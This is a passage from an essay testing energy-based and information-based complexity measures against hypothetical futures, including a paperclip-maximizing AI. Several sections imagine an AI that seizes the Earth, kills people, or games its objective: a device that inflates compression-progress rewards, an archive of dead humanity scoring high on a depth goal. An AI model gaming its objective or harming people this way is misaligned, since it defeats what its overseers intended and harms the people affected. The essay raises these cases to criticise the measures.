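Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space today, it is a hundredth of that, so a joule allows a hundred times as many erasures. The limit applies only to erasing. A computer can in principle avoid most erasures by keeping its intermediate results, copying out the answer and then running the calculation backwards. It would still have to erase some bits to correct errors and to clear memory for new uses. The amount of thinking that a given amount of energy supports could therefore increase enormously, and the energy measures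 would not count any of that increase.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) took this reasoning to an extreme in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. They wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens in a universe old enough to have produced many civilizations. Under their aestivation hypothesis, named after the summer sleep of animals that avoid the heat, an early civilization might spread out, secure a large supply of matter, and then go dormant until the universe is colder.

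The faint radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin, and it cools as the universe expands. On current theory, it will stop cooling at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, after some 1.4 trillion years. By Landauer's limit, a joule saved until then could power about 10³⁰ times as many bit erasures as a joule used today. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the Earth's mass, converted to energy in that era, would support more computing than burning the whole observable universe would now.

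They expect the real gain to be smaller. Their more realistic civilization works at 10⁻⁸ kelvin, a temperature that space will reach in about 270 billion years. It has the matter of a supercluster of galaxies but runs on only 10 billion watts, about as much as a large power plant produces. At that temperature, it could erase 10⁴¹ bits per second. Humanity, using all of its 19 trillion watts at room temperature with perfect efficiency, could erase fewer than 10³⁴. The civilization could therefore do more than ten million times as much computing as humanity, measured by bits erased, yet its K is 0.4, below humanity's 0.73. Its energy rate density is about 10⁻²⁹ erg/s/g if we count the 10⁴³ kilograms of matter that the paper assumes for its memory.

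The civilization has a reason to keep its power low even after it wakes, because its waste heat warms it. When that heat sets the temperature T, T grows as the fourth root of the power P, so the number of bits the civilization can erase with a fixed store of energy shrinks as P^(−1/4). Using the store ten thousand times more slowly allows ten times as much computing in total, but it lowers K by 0.4.

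Sandberg and colleagues, like Bostrom, think that more resources help with nearly any goal, so this plan would suit nearly any goal. Civilizations that wanted knowledge or as many happy minds as possible would have the same reason to wait as an AI that wanted something no human cares about. While they slept, all of them would score close to zero on a measure of current energy flow. The finished stockpile of paperclips would too, so the measure cannot distinguish it from a sleeping civilization with nearly all of its life ahead of it.

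Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that there is no need to wait. Landauer's limit depends on the temperature of the place where the computer dumps its entropy. Sandberg and colleagues assume that this place has to be the background radiation of space, but the present universe is full of other places, because stars, planets and clouds of gas are far from equilibrium with one another. Bennett and colleagues describe an engine that runs on the heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one and uses the work to pump entropy out of a computer's memory into the cold body. It can continue until the two bodies reach the same temperature. The number of bits that it can erase is

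N = (S_max − S) ÷ ln 2

where S is the entropy of the two bodies together at the start, S_max is the most they could hold with the same energy, and both are in units of Boltzmann's constant. Physicists call the difference negentropy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of memory at any time, and the temperature of space does not enter the formula.

Waiting would become worthwhile only after the civilization had taken control of all the matter it could reach and brought it all to a single temperature. From then on, it could exploit only the temperature difference between that matter and the cooling sky. Using each small drop in the sky's temperature as it came would yield almost nothing, because the gain is proportional to the square of the drop. Ten drops, each a tenth as large, together yield only a tenth as much as one large drop. The civilization would therefore do best to wait until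 the sky was as cold as it would get. Bennett and colleagues doubt whether even this incentive to wait would remain in a more realistic model of the universe.

Their objection is convincing for the present era, when hot stars shine into cold space and negentropy is plentiful. It removes the reason to sleep but doesn't solve the efficiency problem. In their account too, a civilization is limited by how much entropy its surroundings can still absorb, not by how fast energy flows. An engine like the one they describe reaches its ideal efficiency only when it runs extremely slowly, so a civilization that wanted to get the most out of its matter would still keep its power low. It would also have a reason to put out the stars, which use up negentropy without benefiting it, though Bennett and colleagues allow that it might keep a few as public art.

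In both papers, the civilization acquires matter early. Sandberg and colleagues have it expand to secure its raw materials, and Bennett and colleagues argue that the cooling of space gives it an extra motive to seize even matter that is inert and already in equilibrium. A values-indifferent AI that followed either plan would take the Earth near the beginning. Its energy score would then stay near zero for hundreds of billions of years on the first plan and could be high from the start on the second, but the people who had been living on the Earth would fare the same either way.

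## Do information-based measures of complexity give a different verdict?

The energy measures give equal scores to any two systems with the same power and mass, however their matter is arranged. Information-based measures start from that arrangement. In *Organized Complexity*, Delahaye and Vidal (2016) propose adding a measure of computation to Chaisson's scale, because energy flow alone does not show how much computing a system does.

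Barnett (2023), in *The Problem with the Concept of Complexity*, counts more than 40 ways of measuring complexity. Many of the information-based measures use a string of 0s and 1s that describes an object, and differ in which property of the string they calculate.

### The shortest description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes a computer print x and stop:

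K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here p is a program, ℓ(p) is its length in bits and U is a universal computer, which can run any program. A million 1s in a row have a low K because a short loop can print them. A million coin tosses almost always have a K of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list itself can print it. The choice of computer makes little difference for long strings, since a translator of fixed length lets one machine run another's programs. No program can calculate K for every string, but a file compressor such as gzip gives an upper limit on it.

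Suppose the AI turns the whole Earth into about 6 × 10²⁷ one-gram paperclips, stacked in a regular grid. A program that describes the stockpile needs a description of one clip, a short loop to repeat it, and the number of clips, which takes 93 binary digits. The stockpile is hardly more complex than a single clip. The Earth's forests, cities and people would have needed a far longer description, so this measure does fall when the AI replaces them with paperclips.

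But the number of bits needed to describe something is highest when it is disordered. If the AI left each clip facing left or right at random, the description would need an extra bit per clip, or 6 × 10²⁷ bits in all. That AI would score far higher than one that lined the clips up, and an AI that vaporized the Earth would score higher still. Szabo (1994) points out in *Measuring Complexity* that a hot gas, like the DNA of a California condor, takes a large number of bits to describe.

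The stockpile's low score also depends on ignoring its atoms. A complete description would include their vibrations and every flaw in the metal, and would take far more than 93 bits.

Charles Bennett concludes in *Complexity in the Universe* that Kolmogorov complexity measures randomness. A genome or a book usually contains less information than a random string of the same length, because a genome has to work and a book has to make sense, which rules out most strings.

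### Cream in coffee

Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, wanted a measure that would be low for both perfect order and pure randomness. In their example, cream starts as a layer on top of a cup of coffee and ends up evenly mixed into it. The first and last states are easy to describe, but the swirls that form in between are hard to describe.

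They simulated the cup as a grid of cells, with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the program swapped a particle of cream with a neighboring particle of coffee. To estimate entropy, they compressed a file of the whole grid. To estimate complexity, they first blurred the grid by replacing each cell with the average of the square around it. They then sorted the averages into "mostly coffee", "mostly cream" and "mixed", and compressed the result. They call this measure apparent complexity.

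Entropy rose throughout the simulation, while apparent complexity rose and then fell. Its peak grew in proportion to the width of the grid. The same pattern appeared in a second version, in which cream particles moved independently and could share a cell, even though Aaronson and colleagues prove that apparent complexity never becomes large in that version. Their method of sorting cells into categories could create false complexity, because where cream shades smoothly into coffee, tiny fluctuations push cells back and forth across the line between two categories. The researchers therefore tried an improved method with seven categories, which also let a cell move up or down by one category if that made the file smaller.

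Apparent complexity depends on how someone chooses to blur the picture, and that choice might reflect the quirks of human eyesight more than anything in the cup. Aaronson and colleagues reply that the choice is no more arbitrary than those physicists make when they define entropy. Particles interact with their neighbours, so it makes sense to average over neighbouring cells. This is a good defence of apparent complexity as a physical quantity.

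With this measure, the tidy stockpile and the vaporized Earth both score low, and a living Earth scores higher. But the coffee scores highest partway through a process that nobody controls, and destruction can also raise the score partway through. If an earthquake hit a suburb of identical houses on a regular grid, flattening some, tilting others and leaving a few standing, the suburb would become harder to describe, even after blurring. An AI that was tearing the suburb apart could also raise its apparent complexity for a while, and the score would fall only as the destruction neared completion.

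### Counting only the regularities

Effective complexity separates pattern from noise without blurring the data. Gell-Mann and Lloyd define it as the length of a highly compressed description of a thing's regularities. In *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008), Ay, Müller and Szkoła make this precise by comparing it to a scientist's search for a theory that explains some data. They treat a theory as a probability distribution, E, over all possible strings. K(E) is the length of the shortest description of E, and the entropy H(E) measures how much E leaves to chance. A good theory makes the actual data x a typical outcome and keeps the total, K(E) + H(E), close to K(x). The effective complexity of x is the K(E) of the simplest good theory.

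For a million coin tosses, the simplest good theory is "a million tosses of a fair coin". It takes few bits to state and leaves everything else to chance, so the effective complexity is close to zero. The stockpile also scores low, because "a grid of these clips" describes it fully. A human society seems to need a much longer theory, since its languages, laws, tools and living bodies follow many different rules.

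Describing the AI that made the clips might also take a long theory. To convert a planet, the AI would need a great deal of information about mining, metals and probably people, and all of it would count toward the AI's score. That score would fall sharply only when the AI turned its own hardware into clips.

The expanding machine economy could have high effective complexity for the same reason, but expansion alone would add almost nothing. If the AI filled space with copies of one factory, each doubling of their number would add about one bit to the description, while the same expansion would keep raising the score on the Kardashev scale. The economy's effective complexity would rise steadily if the AI kept inventing new kinds of machine, whether or not anyone in the economy was conscious.

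Aaronson and colleagues raise a deeper problem for sophistication, a closely related measure. A short program with some random steps almost always produces a string with low sophistication, because "a typical output of this program" is a short theory of that string. Their coffee simulation is a program of this kind. If the universe began in a simple state and follows simple laws, nearly everything in it, including people, could get a low score for the same reason. Limiting the theory's computing time removes the problem, but then the score depends on the chosen limit.

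### Logical depth and the beer can

Bennett prefers a measure based on time, called logical depth. A string's logical depth is roughly the time its shortest program takes to print it. He treats the shortest program as the most plausible explanation of the string, so its running time represents how many steps the string's most plausible history took. His essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) more fully defines an object as d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than it needs to be. Each unnecessary bit makes that program's explanation of the object half as likely.

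A row of zeros is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A random string is shallow too, because its shortest program contains the string and copies it out. Delahaye and Vidal give an example that is probably deeper, in which a walker in a forest finds a million binary digits of pi carved into a tree. Chance could not plausibly have produced them, and the best explanation is that somebody or something calculated them.

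Bennett's main argument for depth is that it obeys a slow growth law, under which a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. He rejects some other measures because they break this law. One of them counts the information that distant parts of an object share, as cells at opposite ends of an animal share a genome. Shattering a piece of glass with a hammer instantly creates a vast amount of shared information, because the broken pieces have matching edges, but we wouldn't call the shattered glass as complex as an animal.

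Depth also ranks life above stars, without dividing by mass. The Sun's mix of hydrogen and helium shows its age, but its hot, churning gas soon wipes out most other traces of its past. A single bacterium carries evidence of billions of years of evolution. A flask full of its descendants is hardly any deeper than the one bacterium, because they all carry much the same evidence. Szabo thinks depth comes closer to measuring value than a count of bits does.

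The finished stockpile is a harder case. In a conference talk, Bennett showed a beer-can pull-tab he had found outside the hotel. He called it trivial and worthless, but said it was so unlikely to exist without something like biological evolution that it probably made the ground around it nearly as deep as the civilization that produced the beer. Asked to compare it with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, he said the Alhambra was deeper, "but maybe not much". By this reasoning, a paperclip is nearly as deep as the AI that made it.

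Delahaye and Vidal, however, say that a deep object cannot be trivial. A thousand zeros are shallow even if a slow program printed them, because a shorter program prints them faster. A short, fast program can also describe the few bends in a paperclip's wire, so a perfectly uniform clip seems shallow under the formal definition. Bennett's estimate would hold only if the clip had enough further detail, such as tool marks or an unusual alloy, to make a long industrial history its shortest explanation. Nobody can settle the matter by calculation, because depth, like K, is uncomputable.

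The total for the stockpile also depends on how we count copies. In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye propose treating depth as an intrinsic value and discuss several ways of combining the depths of different things. If we measure the depth of the whole collection at once, two identical books are worth about as much as one, but if we add up the depths of the separate items, they are worth twice as much. The stockpile, a planet of paperclips, is therefore worth about as much as one paperclip by the first method and 6 × 10²⁷ times as much by the second, making it worth more than any civilization in history. Vidal and Delahaye leave the choice open, and note that people who want to maximize happiness also have to choose between totals, averages and other sums.

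Depth has a more serious fault, because it measures an object's past. Delahaye and Vidal say that a person's body has almost the same depth just after death as just before. If an AI killed everyone in the low-energy civilization and froze the bodies, the civilization's depth would hardly change. There is also no reason to expect happy lives to have more depth than miserable ones, since both depend on the same long evolution.

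Depth can also undervalue organized objects. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) points out that some highly organized objects have a long description but take little computation to produce from it. Such objects could get a low depth score.

### Assembly theory

Assembly theory measures objects by their assembly index, which *The Free-Market Algorithm* (2026) defines as the smallest number of joining operations needed to make an object from basic building blocks. Parts can be reused once they exist. For example, ABABABAB has an index of 3 because it can be made by joining A to B, then two copies of AB, then two copies of ABAB. A string of eight different letters would need seven joins.

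Sharma and colleagues, who set out the theory's general form in 2023, combined the index with the number of copies:

A = Σ e^(aᵢ) (nᵢ − 1) ÷ N

Here aᵢ is the assembly index of each kind of object, nᵢ is the number of copies of it and N is the total number of objects. A thousand copies of one object with an index of 20 score about 485 million, while a thousand different objects with the same index score zero, because every nᵢ − 1 is zero. *The Physics of Causation* (2026) gives a revised formula, but one-of-a-kind objects still add nothing to the score.

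Copies matter because the theory is meant to detect selection. Chance might produce one intricate object, but supporters argue that it could not produce many identical ones. A planet of paperclips would therefore be strong evidence of selection. It would score no more than 0.1% higher than a drawer with a thousand of the same clips, and both would score higher than a museum in which every painting was unique.

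These results change if the objects counted are molecules. Living bodies contain huge numbers of identical, intricate proteins, while a steel clip is mostly iron atoms, which need no joining. Counted this way, the low-energy civilization scores far higher than both the stockpile and an economy of metal and silicon machines. But this advantage comes from chemistry, so an unconscious machine made of proteins would score as well as a person, and a conscious mind on a silicon chip would score badly.

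Critics doubt that assembly theory is new or that it explains anything. *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) argues that the assembly index is a kind of data compression, like that used in zip files, and approximates Kolmogorov complexity without explaining selection or evolution. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy* (2024) argues that simple statistical programs make the theory redundant. *Which Structures Carry Information?* (2024) is more favourable and treats assembly theory as a distinct way of inferring past selection, but notes that it does not model the functions for which selection might have favoured an object.

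This dispute matters less for judging value than for biology. If the supporters are right, a high score correctly indicates that some process selected and copied the clips, but not that the clips were worth making.

### Functional information

Functional information, a measure that the mineralogist Robert Hazen and the astrobiologist Michael Wong have promoted, does take function into account:

I = −log₂ F

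F is the share of all possible arrangements of a system's parts that perform a chosen function at least as well as the actual arrangement. Functional information, I, is about 20 bits if F is one in a million and about 30 bits if F is one in a billion. In 2023, Wong, Hazen and colleagues proposed, as a law of nature, that functional information increases when a system takes on many different arrangements and selection favours those that perform some function.

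Calculating the score requires choosing a function, and making paperclips counts as one. Few arrangements of steel and silicon could make a thousand clips a second, and fewer still could make a million, so the AI's score would rise each time it improved its factories. The low-energy civilization would score close to zero. The finished stockpile would score exactly zero, because it makes no clips and every possible arrangement does at least as well. If the chosen function were supporting conscious lives, the civilization would score high and the machine economy would score zero.

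Functional information can therefore produce the ranking most people would want, but only if they first decide what is worth doing. Barnett similarly says that by complexity big historians really mean "useful" complexity, the kind that helped bring about a complex society of advanced sentient beings. He imagines putting a human body through a giant mixer and reassembling the pieces with as many connections as before. A count of parts and connections might not fall, but the result would almost certainly be a useless mess. The example is convincing because readers already care about what a living body can do.

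Bennett avoids defining complexity by function for another reason. He says that a dead body, a book and a fossil all seem complex, even though they do nothing. That choice makes sense for a theory of how complexity arises, but it means his measure can't distinguish a living organism from one that died recently.

### What would an AI build to maximize these scores?

A measure may rank familiar things sensibly and still give its highest score to something worthless. One way to check for this is to imagine a powerful AI whose only goal is to raise the score.

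The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed a goal of this kind. His *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) suggests that intelligent agents do, or should, store everything they observe and look for shorter ways to encode it. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) describes rewarding an agent when its compression improves. For example, Newton's law of gravity replaced long lists of observations with a short rule, and Einstein's general relativity compactly explained many of the remaining exceptions. Schmidhuber sees the same drive in infants, composers and comedians. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, he proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal for an AI because it would lead the AI to pursue science and art.

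Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, replied during the question session that the AI would do better to build a device that encrypted a regular stream of 1s and 0s and then revealed the key. Suppose the device encrypts a trillion zeros with a 256-bit key. The output looks random at first, so the AI needs about a trillion bits to store it. Once the device reveals the key, the AI can store just the key and a short program that regenerates the output. It has gained nearly a trillion bits of compression without learning anything about the world, and the device can start again with a new key.

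Schmidhuber's theory can deal with simpler tricks. An AI would gain nothing by staring at a blank wall, which it could already compress almost completely, or at random static, which it could never compress. He also argues that short explanations of the past usually help to predict the future, so any intelligent system with goals should want them. This is a good reason to value compression as a means to other goals, but it applies equally to an AI whose goal is to make paperclips.

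Compression progress would need a rule against self-made puzzles to work as a final goal. One such rule would count only patterns that the AI finds in nature. That would rule out the encryption device, but also any music, jokes and paintings that the AI made, and Schmidhuber wanted the goal to encourage art.

The other measures have similar problems. To maximize Kolmogorov complexity, an AI would turn everything into random noise. To maximize apparent complexity, it would make random blotches just large enough to remain visible after the blurring. High sophistication is harder to achieve. Aaronson and colleagues say the only known way to produce a highly sophisticated string is an exotic construction from mathematical logic. There is no reason to think anyone would value the result.

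Under the 2023 assembly formula, two identical copies of one gigantic object would probably score highest. A third copy would leave less matter for each, and the score rises so steeply with the assembly index that the loss would outweigh the gain. The objects with the highest index have few repeated parts, so both copies would look like random heaps. Because N counts every object, any remaining people would lower the score.

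An AI that maximized logical depth would run long computations and keep the results. Vidal and Delahaye give Bitcoin's blockchain as a practical example of the link between depth and intrinsic value. The blockchain is a public record of payments that takes an immense amount of computing to produce. An AI could fill the solar system with machines that kept extending a blockchain even if no one were left to use it.

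An online post, *Proposal*, tries to avoid such outcomes by tying depth to human history. Its author suggests that a superintelligence should maximize D(u/h) ÷ D(u), where D(u) is the depth of the universe and D(u/h) is its depth for a computer that already has a description of humanity, h. Commenters suggested that the AI might replace the contents of human brains with puzzle-solving programs, use people as parts of a giant computer, or torture them if pain made them think harder. The author answered that the formula would penalize computation that made no real use of humanity, but later conceded that it needed changing. *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* proposes this instead:

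g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h)

This is the computing time that a description of humanity saves. It cannot be much greater than D(h), because a computer without the description could work out h first and continue from there. Suppose the universe contained little except an archive holding a complete record of humanity from the day the AI received its goal. D(u) would be about D(h), and D(u/h) would be close to zero. The AI would have almost the highest possible score, even if everyone in the record were dead.

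A commenter in the discussion *complexity based moral values* explains this kind of failure with a comparison to truth. True beliefs are consistent with each other, but a person who cares only about consistency may change a true belief to fit a false one. Likewise, people value many complex things, but the complexity results from what they value and is not something to pursue for its own sake.

The table compares the test cases at equal mass. The low-energy civilization clearly scores higher than the machine economy in only two rows: assembly theory when the objects counted are molecules, because bodies contain proteins, and functional information when the chosen function requires conscious minds.

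| Measure | Finished stockpile | Machine economy | A star | Low-energy civilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | very low if tidy | medium | very high | medium |
| Apparent complexity | low | high if its parts vary | low | high |
| Effective complexity | low | high if its designs vary | low | high |
| Logical depth of the whole | low by the formal definition, high by Bennett's estimate | high | low | high |
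| Assembly, counting whole objects | depends on the clip's index | high for mass-produced machines | zero if unique | high for mass-produced goods, zero for unique people and artworks |
| Assembly, counting molecules | very low | low if metal and silicon | very low | high |
| Functional information for making clips | zero | high | zero | near zero |
| Functional information for supporting conscious lives | zero | zero | zero unless it has inhabited planets | high |

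## Do candles, hurricanes and black holes score as progress too?

Simple physical systems that Chaisson did not use when choosing his formula provide an independent test of it, and some rank far above people.

A lit candle gives off about 80 watts. If it weighs 50 grams, that is 1,600 watts per kilogram, or 16 million erg/s/g. This is about a hundred times the score of a human brain, and more than the 11.5 million for a machine economy built from Mercury. The candle's score rises as it burns down, because its power stays the same while its mass falls. With 5 grams of wax left, it scores 160 million.

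A defender could reply that a candle burns for only about eight hours, so its average score over a longer period would be much lower. When Chaisson checks his scores for trees, he similarly takes the heat from burning a year's growth of wood and averages it over the year. Treated this way, the candle would still score about 14,000, slightly more than a tomato plant and several times as much as a lizard, which is hard to accept as a measure of complexity.

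A hurricane gets its energy from water vapour that condenses into rain. If the rain averages 1.5 centimetres a day over the whole storm, 15 kilograms of water condense above each square metre daily and release heat at about 430 watts. The air in that column weighs about 10 tonnes, so the storm scores roughly 400 erg/s/g, about half the average for plants. A storm 1,300 kilometres across would release about 30 times as much power as humanity uses, but its score is low because that power is spread over a great mass of air. Only a small part of the heat drives the winds, and counting that part alone would make the score much lower.

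A black hole gives off no light, but the gas that spirals into it can shine more brightly than a galaxy. If the gas gets too bright, the pressure of its light pushes away any more gas that would fall in. This sets a maximum brightness, called the Eddington limit, which is proportional to the black hole's mass. The mass therefore cancels out of the energy rate density:

Φ = 4πGm_p c ÷ σ_T ≈ 63,000 erg/s/g

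Here G is the gravitational constant, m_p is the mass of a proton, c is the speed of light and σ_T measures how strongly electrons scatter light. Any black hole taking in gas at this limit scores somewhat higher than the average animal, whether it has the mass of ten Suns or a billion. Most black holes take in far less gas and score far lower.

The candle's lead is the most damaging of these results. A hurricane has an eye, spiral bands of rain and winds that circulate over hundreds of kilometres, yet it scores about one forty-thousandth as much as the candle. The candle also burns steadily, well within what Chaisson would call its optimum range, so he cannot dismiss its score as that of a system about to break down.

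### Black holes and entropy

Someone who treats entropy production as the mark of progress gets a more extreme result. The entropy of a black hole that is not rotating is

S = 4πkGM² ÷ (ħc)

where M is its mass, k is Boltzmann's constant and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Because the mass is squared, a black hole with twice the mass has four times the entropy. Turning the Sun into a black hole would multiply its entropy by several billion billion.

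Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, put the entropy of all supermassive black holes in the observable universe at about 3 × 10¹⁰⁴ k, compared with about 10⁸¹ k for all the stars. Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy*, used newer estimates of black hole masses and got a much lower figure, about 9 × 10¹⁰¹ k. That is still more than a trillion times the entropy of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Both papers give a far larger value, about 3 × 10¹²² k, for the cosmic event horizon, the boundary beyond which light sent now will never reach us. However, the horizon is not part of the universe's contents.

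Entropy never falls overall, so these totals also indicate which processes have produced the most of it. Life's contribution is tiny. Over five billion years, the Earth produces less than 10⁵⁵ k by turning sunlight into heat, while dropping the whole planet into the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way would produce more than 10⁷⁸ k. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an online essay, notes that feeding nutrients to a growing colony of bacteria always produces less entropy than throwing them into any realistic black hole left by a star. An AI that wanted to maximize entropy would therefore drop planets, people and eventually its own machines into black holes.

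Supporters of e/acc could answer that they care about what civilizations do with free energy, but their texts are ambiguous about this. According to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the universe favours matter that captures free energy and converts it "to more entropy", while the movement aims to convert free energy "to utility". The physics that the *Notes* cites includes entropy but not utility.

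### From reversed films to dissipative adaptation

That physics comes from Jeremy England, who worked on it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It starts from a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999:

P(reverse) ÷ P(forward) = e^(−ΔS)

P(forward) is the probability that a system follows a particular path, and P(reverse) is the probability that it follows the same path backwards. ΔS is the entropy that the forward process adds to the surroundings, in units of k. If a billiard ball with one joule of energy rolls to a stop at room temperature, ΔS is about 2.4 × 10²⁰. The cloth could return its heat and set the ball rolling again, but the probability is about e^(−2.4 × 10²⁰). The relation compares each path only with its own reverse.

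*Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012) extended this from exact paths to states an observer can recognize, such as "one bacterium" and "two bacteria". It showed that going from one state to another must produce, on average, at least −ln P of entropy, where P is the probability of going back in the same amount of time. A change that is very unlikely to reverse itself must therefore produce a lot of entropy on average.

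For E. coli, going back would mean a new cell falling apart into the food it came from. England estimated how unlikely this is from three figures. A cell has about 1.6 billion peptide bonds, which hold its proteins together. Each bond lasts about 600 years on average before it breaks by itself, and a cell can divide in 20 minutes. He concluded that a dividing bacterium gives off less than three times the minimum heat physics allows.

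The result sets a minimum on the heat a replicator must release. It does not imply that things that release more heat are more likely to appear, as England's comparison of two molecules shows. RNA that copies itself in an hour and lasts about four years must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction that joins it together supplies about 10. DNA lasts far longer, so copying it at the same speed would require at least 16. The same reaction cannot supply that much, so DNA, which has the higher minimum, could not replicate this way.

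Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, disputes a popular reading of this bound as a universal law that ties heat to growth. Suppose each of n replicators has a fixed rate g of copying itself and a fixed rate d of falling back into its raw materials. The entropy σ produced in making one copy must then satisfy

σ ≥ ln(g ÷ d) + ln n

for a population of any size. But ln n grows without limit, while making one copy produces a finite amount of entropy, so both rates cannot be fixed. Real organisms usually decay into other waste products. That is a separate process from replication, and no general law links its rate to the heat that copying releases. Kolchinsky accepts the Crooks relation and England's general methods, so the objection is only to this application of them.

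The claim about which futures are favoured rests on a later paper. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, compare two possible outcomes, A and B, of the same starting state:

ln(P_A ÷ P_B) = Δln Ω + Δln P_rev + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that fit the outcome, so disordered outcomes are more likely. P_rev is the probability of returning to the start. It is high when barriers are low, which also makes the outcome easier to reach. Ψ is the average heat released on the way to the outcome, divided by temperature. Φ corrects for how much that heat varies between paths.

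All else equal, the outcome that releases more heat is exponentially more likely. In one of the paper's examples, a particle can hop over a barrier to its left or its right, and an outside force makes the left barrier rise and fall. Hopping left releases heat, and hopping right does not. If the barriers are normally ten times as high as the typical thermal energy, the particle is about 150 times as likely to hop left as right when the left barrier is lowest. England uses the term "dissipative adaptation" for the general tendency of matter that an outside force keeps pushing to pass through arrangements that are good at absorbing energy from that force and giving it off as heat.

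### Where the e/acc reading goes further

The *Notes* concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, but this conclusion uses only one of the equation's four terms. Perunov and colleagues warn that the path with the highest average dissipation need not lead to a likely outcome, because the heat may also vary widely. They add that much of the heat in a driven system can come from "futile cycles", in which the system repeatedly returns to where it started. Such cycles raise Ψ and Φ by the same amount, so they do not favour any outcome. Even in the hopping example, the particle was equally likely to return from either side only because the researchers set the energies that way.

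The equation also counts the heat released in reaching an outcome, which may differ greatly from the energy the outcome then uses. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial" and cites a simulation of simple chemistry by Kachman, Owen and England. The simulated system absorbed a lot of energy while it was changing, but the states it reached were worse at absorbing energy than the ones before them. The finished stockpile fits this pattern, since the AI would release an immense amount of heat while making the paperclips and none after it stopped.

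England's equations apply to a system that exchanges heat with surroundings at a steady temperature while an outside force does work on it. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts the derivation but points out that the universe as a whole does not qualify, because as far as anyone knows nothing outside it supplies fresh energy. The Earth does qualify, with sunlight as the driving force. But calculating the equations' terms for barriers and disorder requires already knowing the chemistry in detail, so the equations cannot predict whether a planet will develop life. Mercury, for example, absorbs roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth does but has no life.

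England and his colleagues were more cautious about what their work means for biology. The journal version of the paper, Perunov, Marsland and England (2016), discusses only "a possible analogy" with how adaptations evolve in living things. Dissipative adaptation may still help to explain how some driven systems organize themselves, but it does not show that history tends towards civilizations that use more energy.

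### Maximum power and maximum entropy production

Older hypotheses come closer to what e/acc needs. In 1922, Lotka proposed that evolution maximizes energy flow as long as unused matter and energy are available. The ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton developed his idea into the maximum power principle, which holds that successful systems get as much useful power as they can from their surroundings. *Dissipation + Utilization = Self-Organization* describes the principle as still important in ecology.

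Rod Swenson proposed a broader rule, the law of maximum entropy production, which says that a system takes whichever available path produces entropy fastest. Eric Schneider and James Kay argued in the 1990s that ecosystems develop in ways that break down the energy of sunlight more and more thoroughly.

Maximum power and maximum entropy production can predict opposite things. When a battery runs a motor, the useful power is

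P_useful = P₀ × η × (1 − η)

where η is the share of the energy that reaches the motor and P₀ is the power that the battery gives out in a short circuit. Useful power is greatest when η is one half. Entropy production is greatest when η is zero, because a short-circuited battery drains as fast as possible and merely heats up. A civilization that followed the second rule would waste as much energy as it could.

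Some evidence supports a tendency towards higher entropy production. Schneider and Kay cited temperature measurements taken from aircraft, which showed that mature forests had cooler surfaces than cleared land. A surface at 300 kelvin produces about 7% more entropy per joule than one at 320 kelvin. *Entropy, Ecology and Evolution* also holds that photosynthesis and growth produce entropy faster than sunlight falling on lifeless ground.

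The difference is small, however, because bare soil also turns the sunlight it absorbs into heat. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* compares a tree with the soil left after it has died and rotted, and finds that the two produce entropy at about the same rate. A new asphalt car park would produce it about as fast, so a universe that favours entropy production would not favour forests much over car parks.

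Rolling currents in a pan of heated water can raise or lower entropy production, depending on how the pan is heated. If the top and bottom stay at fixed temperatures, the currents carry more heat between them and so raise entropy production. But if a burner supplies heat at a fixed rate, the currents cool the bottom of the pan and lower entropy production in the water. Suppose 100 watts flow through the water to a surface at 300 kelvin, and the currents cool the bottom from 360 to 320 kelvin. Entropy production in the water then falls from 0.056 to 0.021 watts per kelvin, so it can't be a general law that such currents raise entropy production.

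Living things also face pressures in both directions. *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution* describes two imaginary contests between species. In one, the species that obtains more energy wins, and in the other, the species that loses less of its energy as heat wins. Both results are plausible because an organism can improve its chances of surviving and reproducing by finding more food or by wasting less of it. *A Drive towards Thermodynamic Efficiency for Dissipative Structures in Chemical Reaction Networks* suggests that even chemical systems may face a pressure towards efficiency. Maximum power and maximum entropy production both seem to describe what happens under particular conditions, and even a universal law would not settle whether anyone should help it along.

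### Counting only systems that maintain or copy themselves

A supporter of the energy measures could try to exclude candles by counting only systems that maintain or copy themselves. This is a natural restriction because living things have that ability in common, and it would also exclude jets and vacuum cleaners, which people have to build and repair.

The loose form of the repair does not exclude even the candle. The flame's heat melts the wax, which climbs the wick and feeds the flame, while the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen. One candle can light another, and a forest fire spreads the same way. A hurricane's winds speed up the evaporation that powers it. Chaisson compares the Sun to a thermostat because the Sun keeps adjusting the balance between its gravity and its internal pressure.

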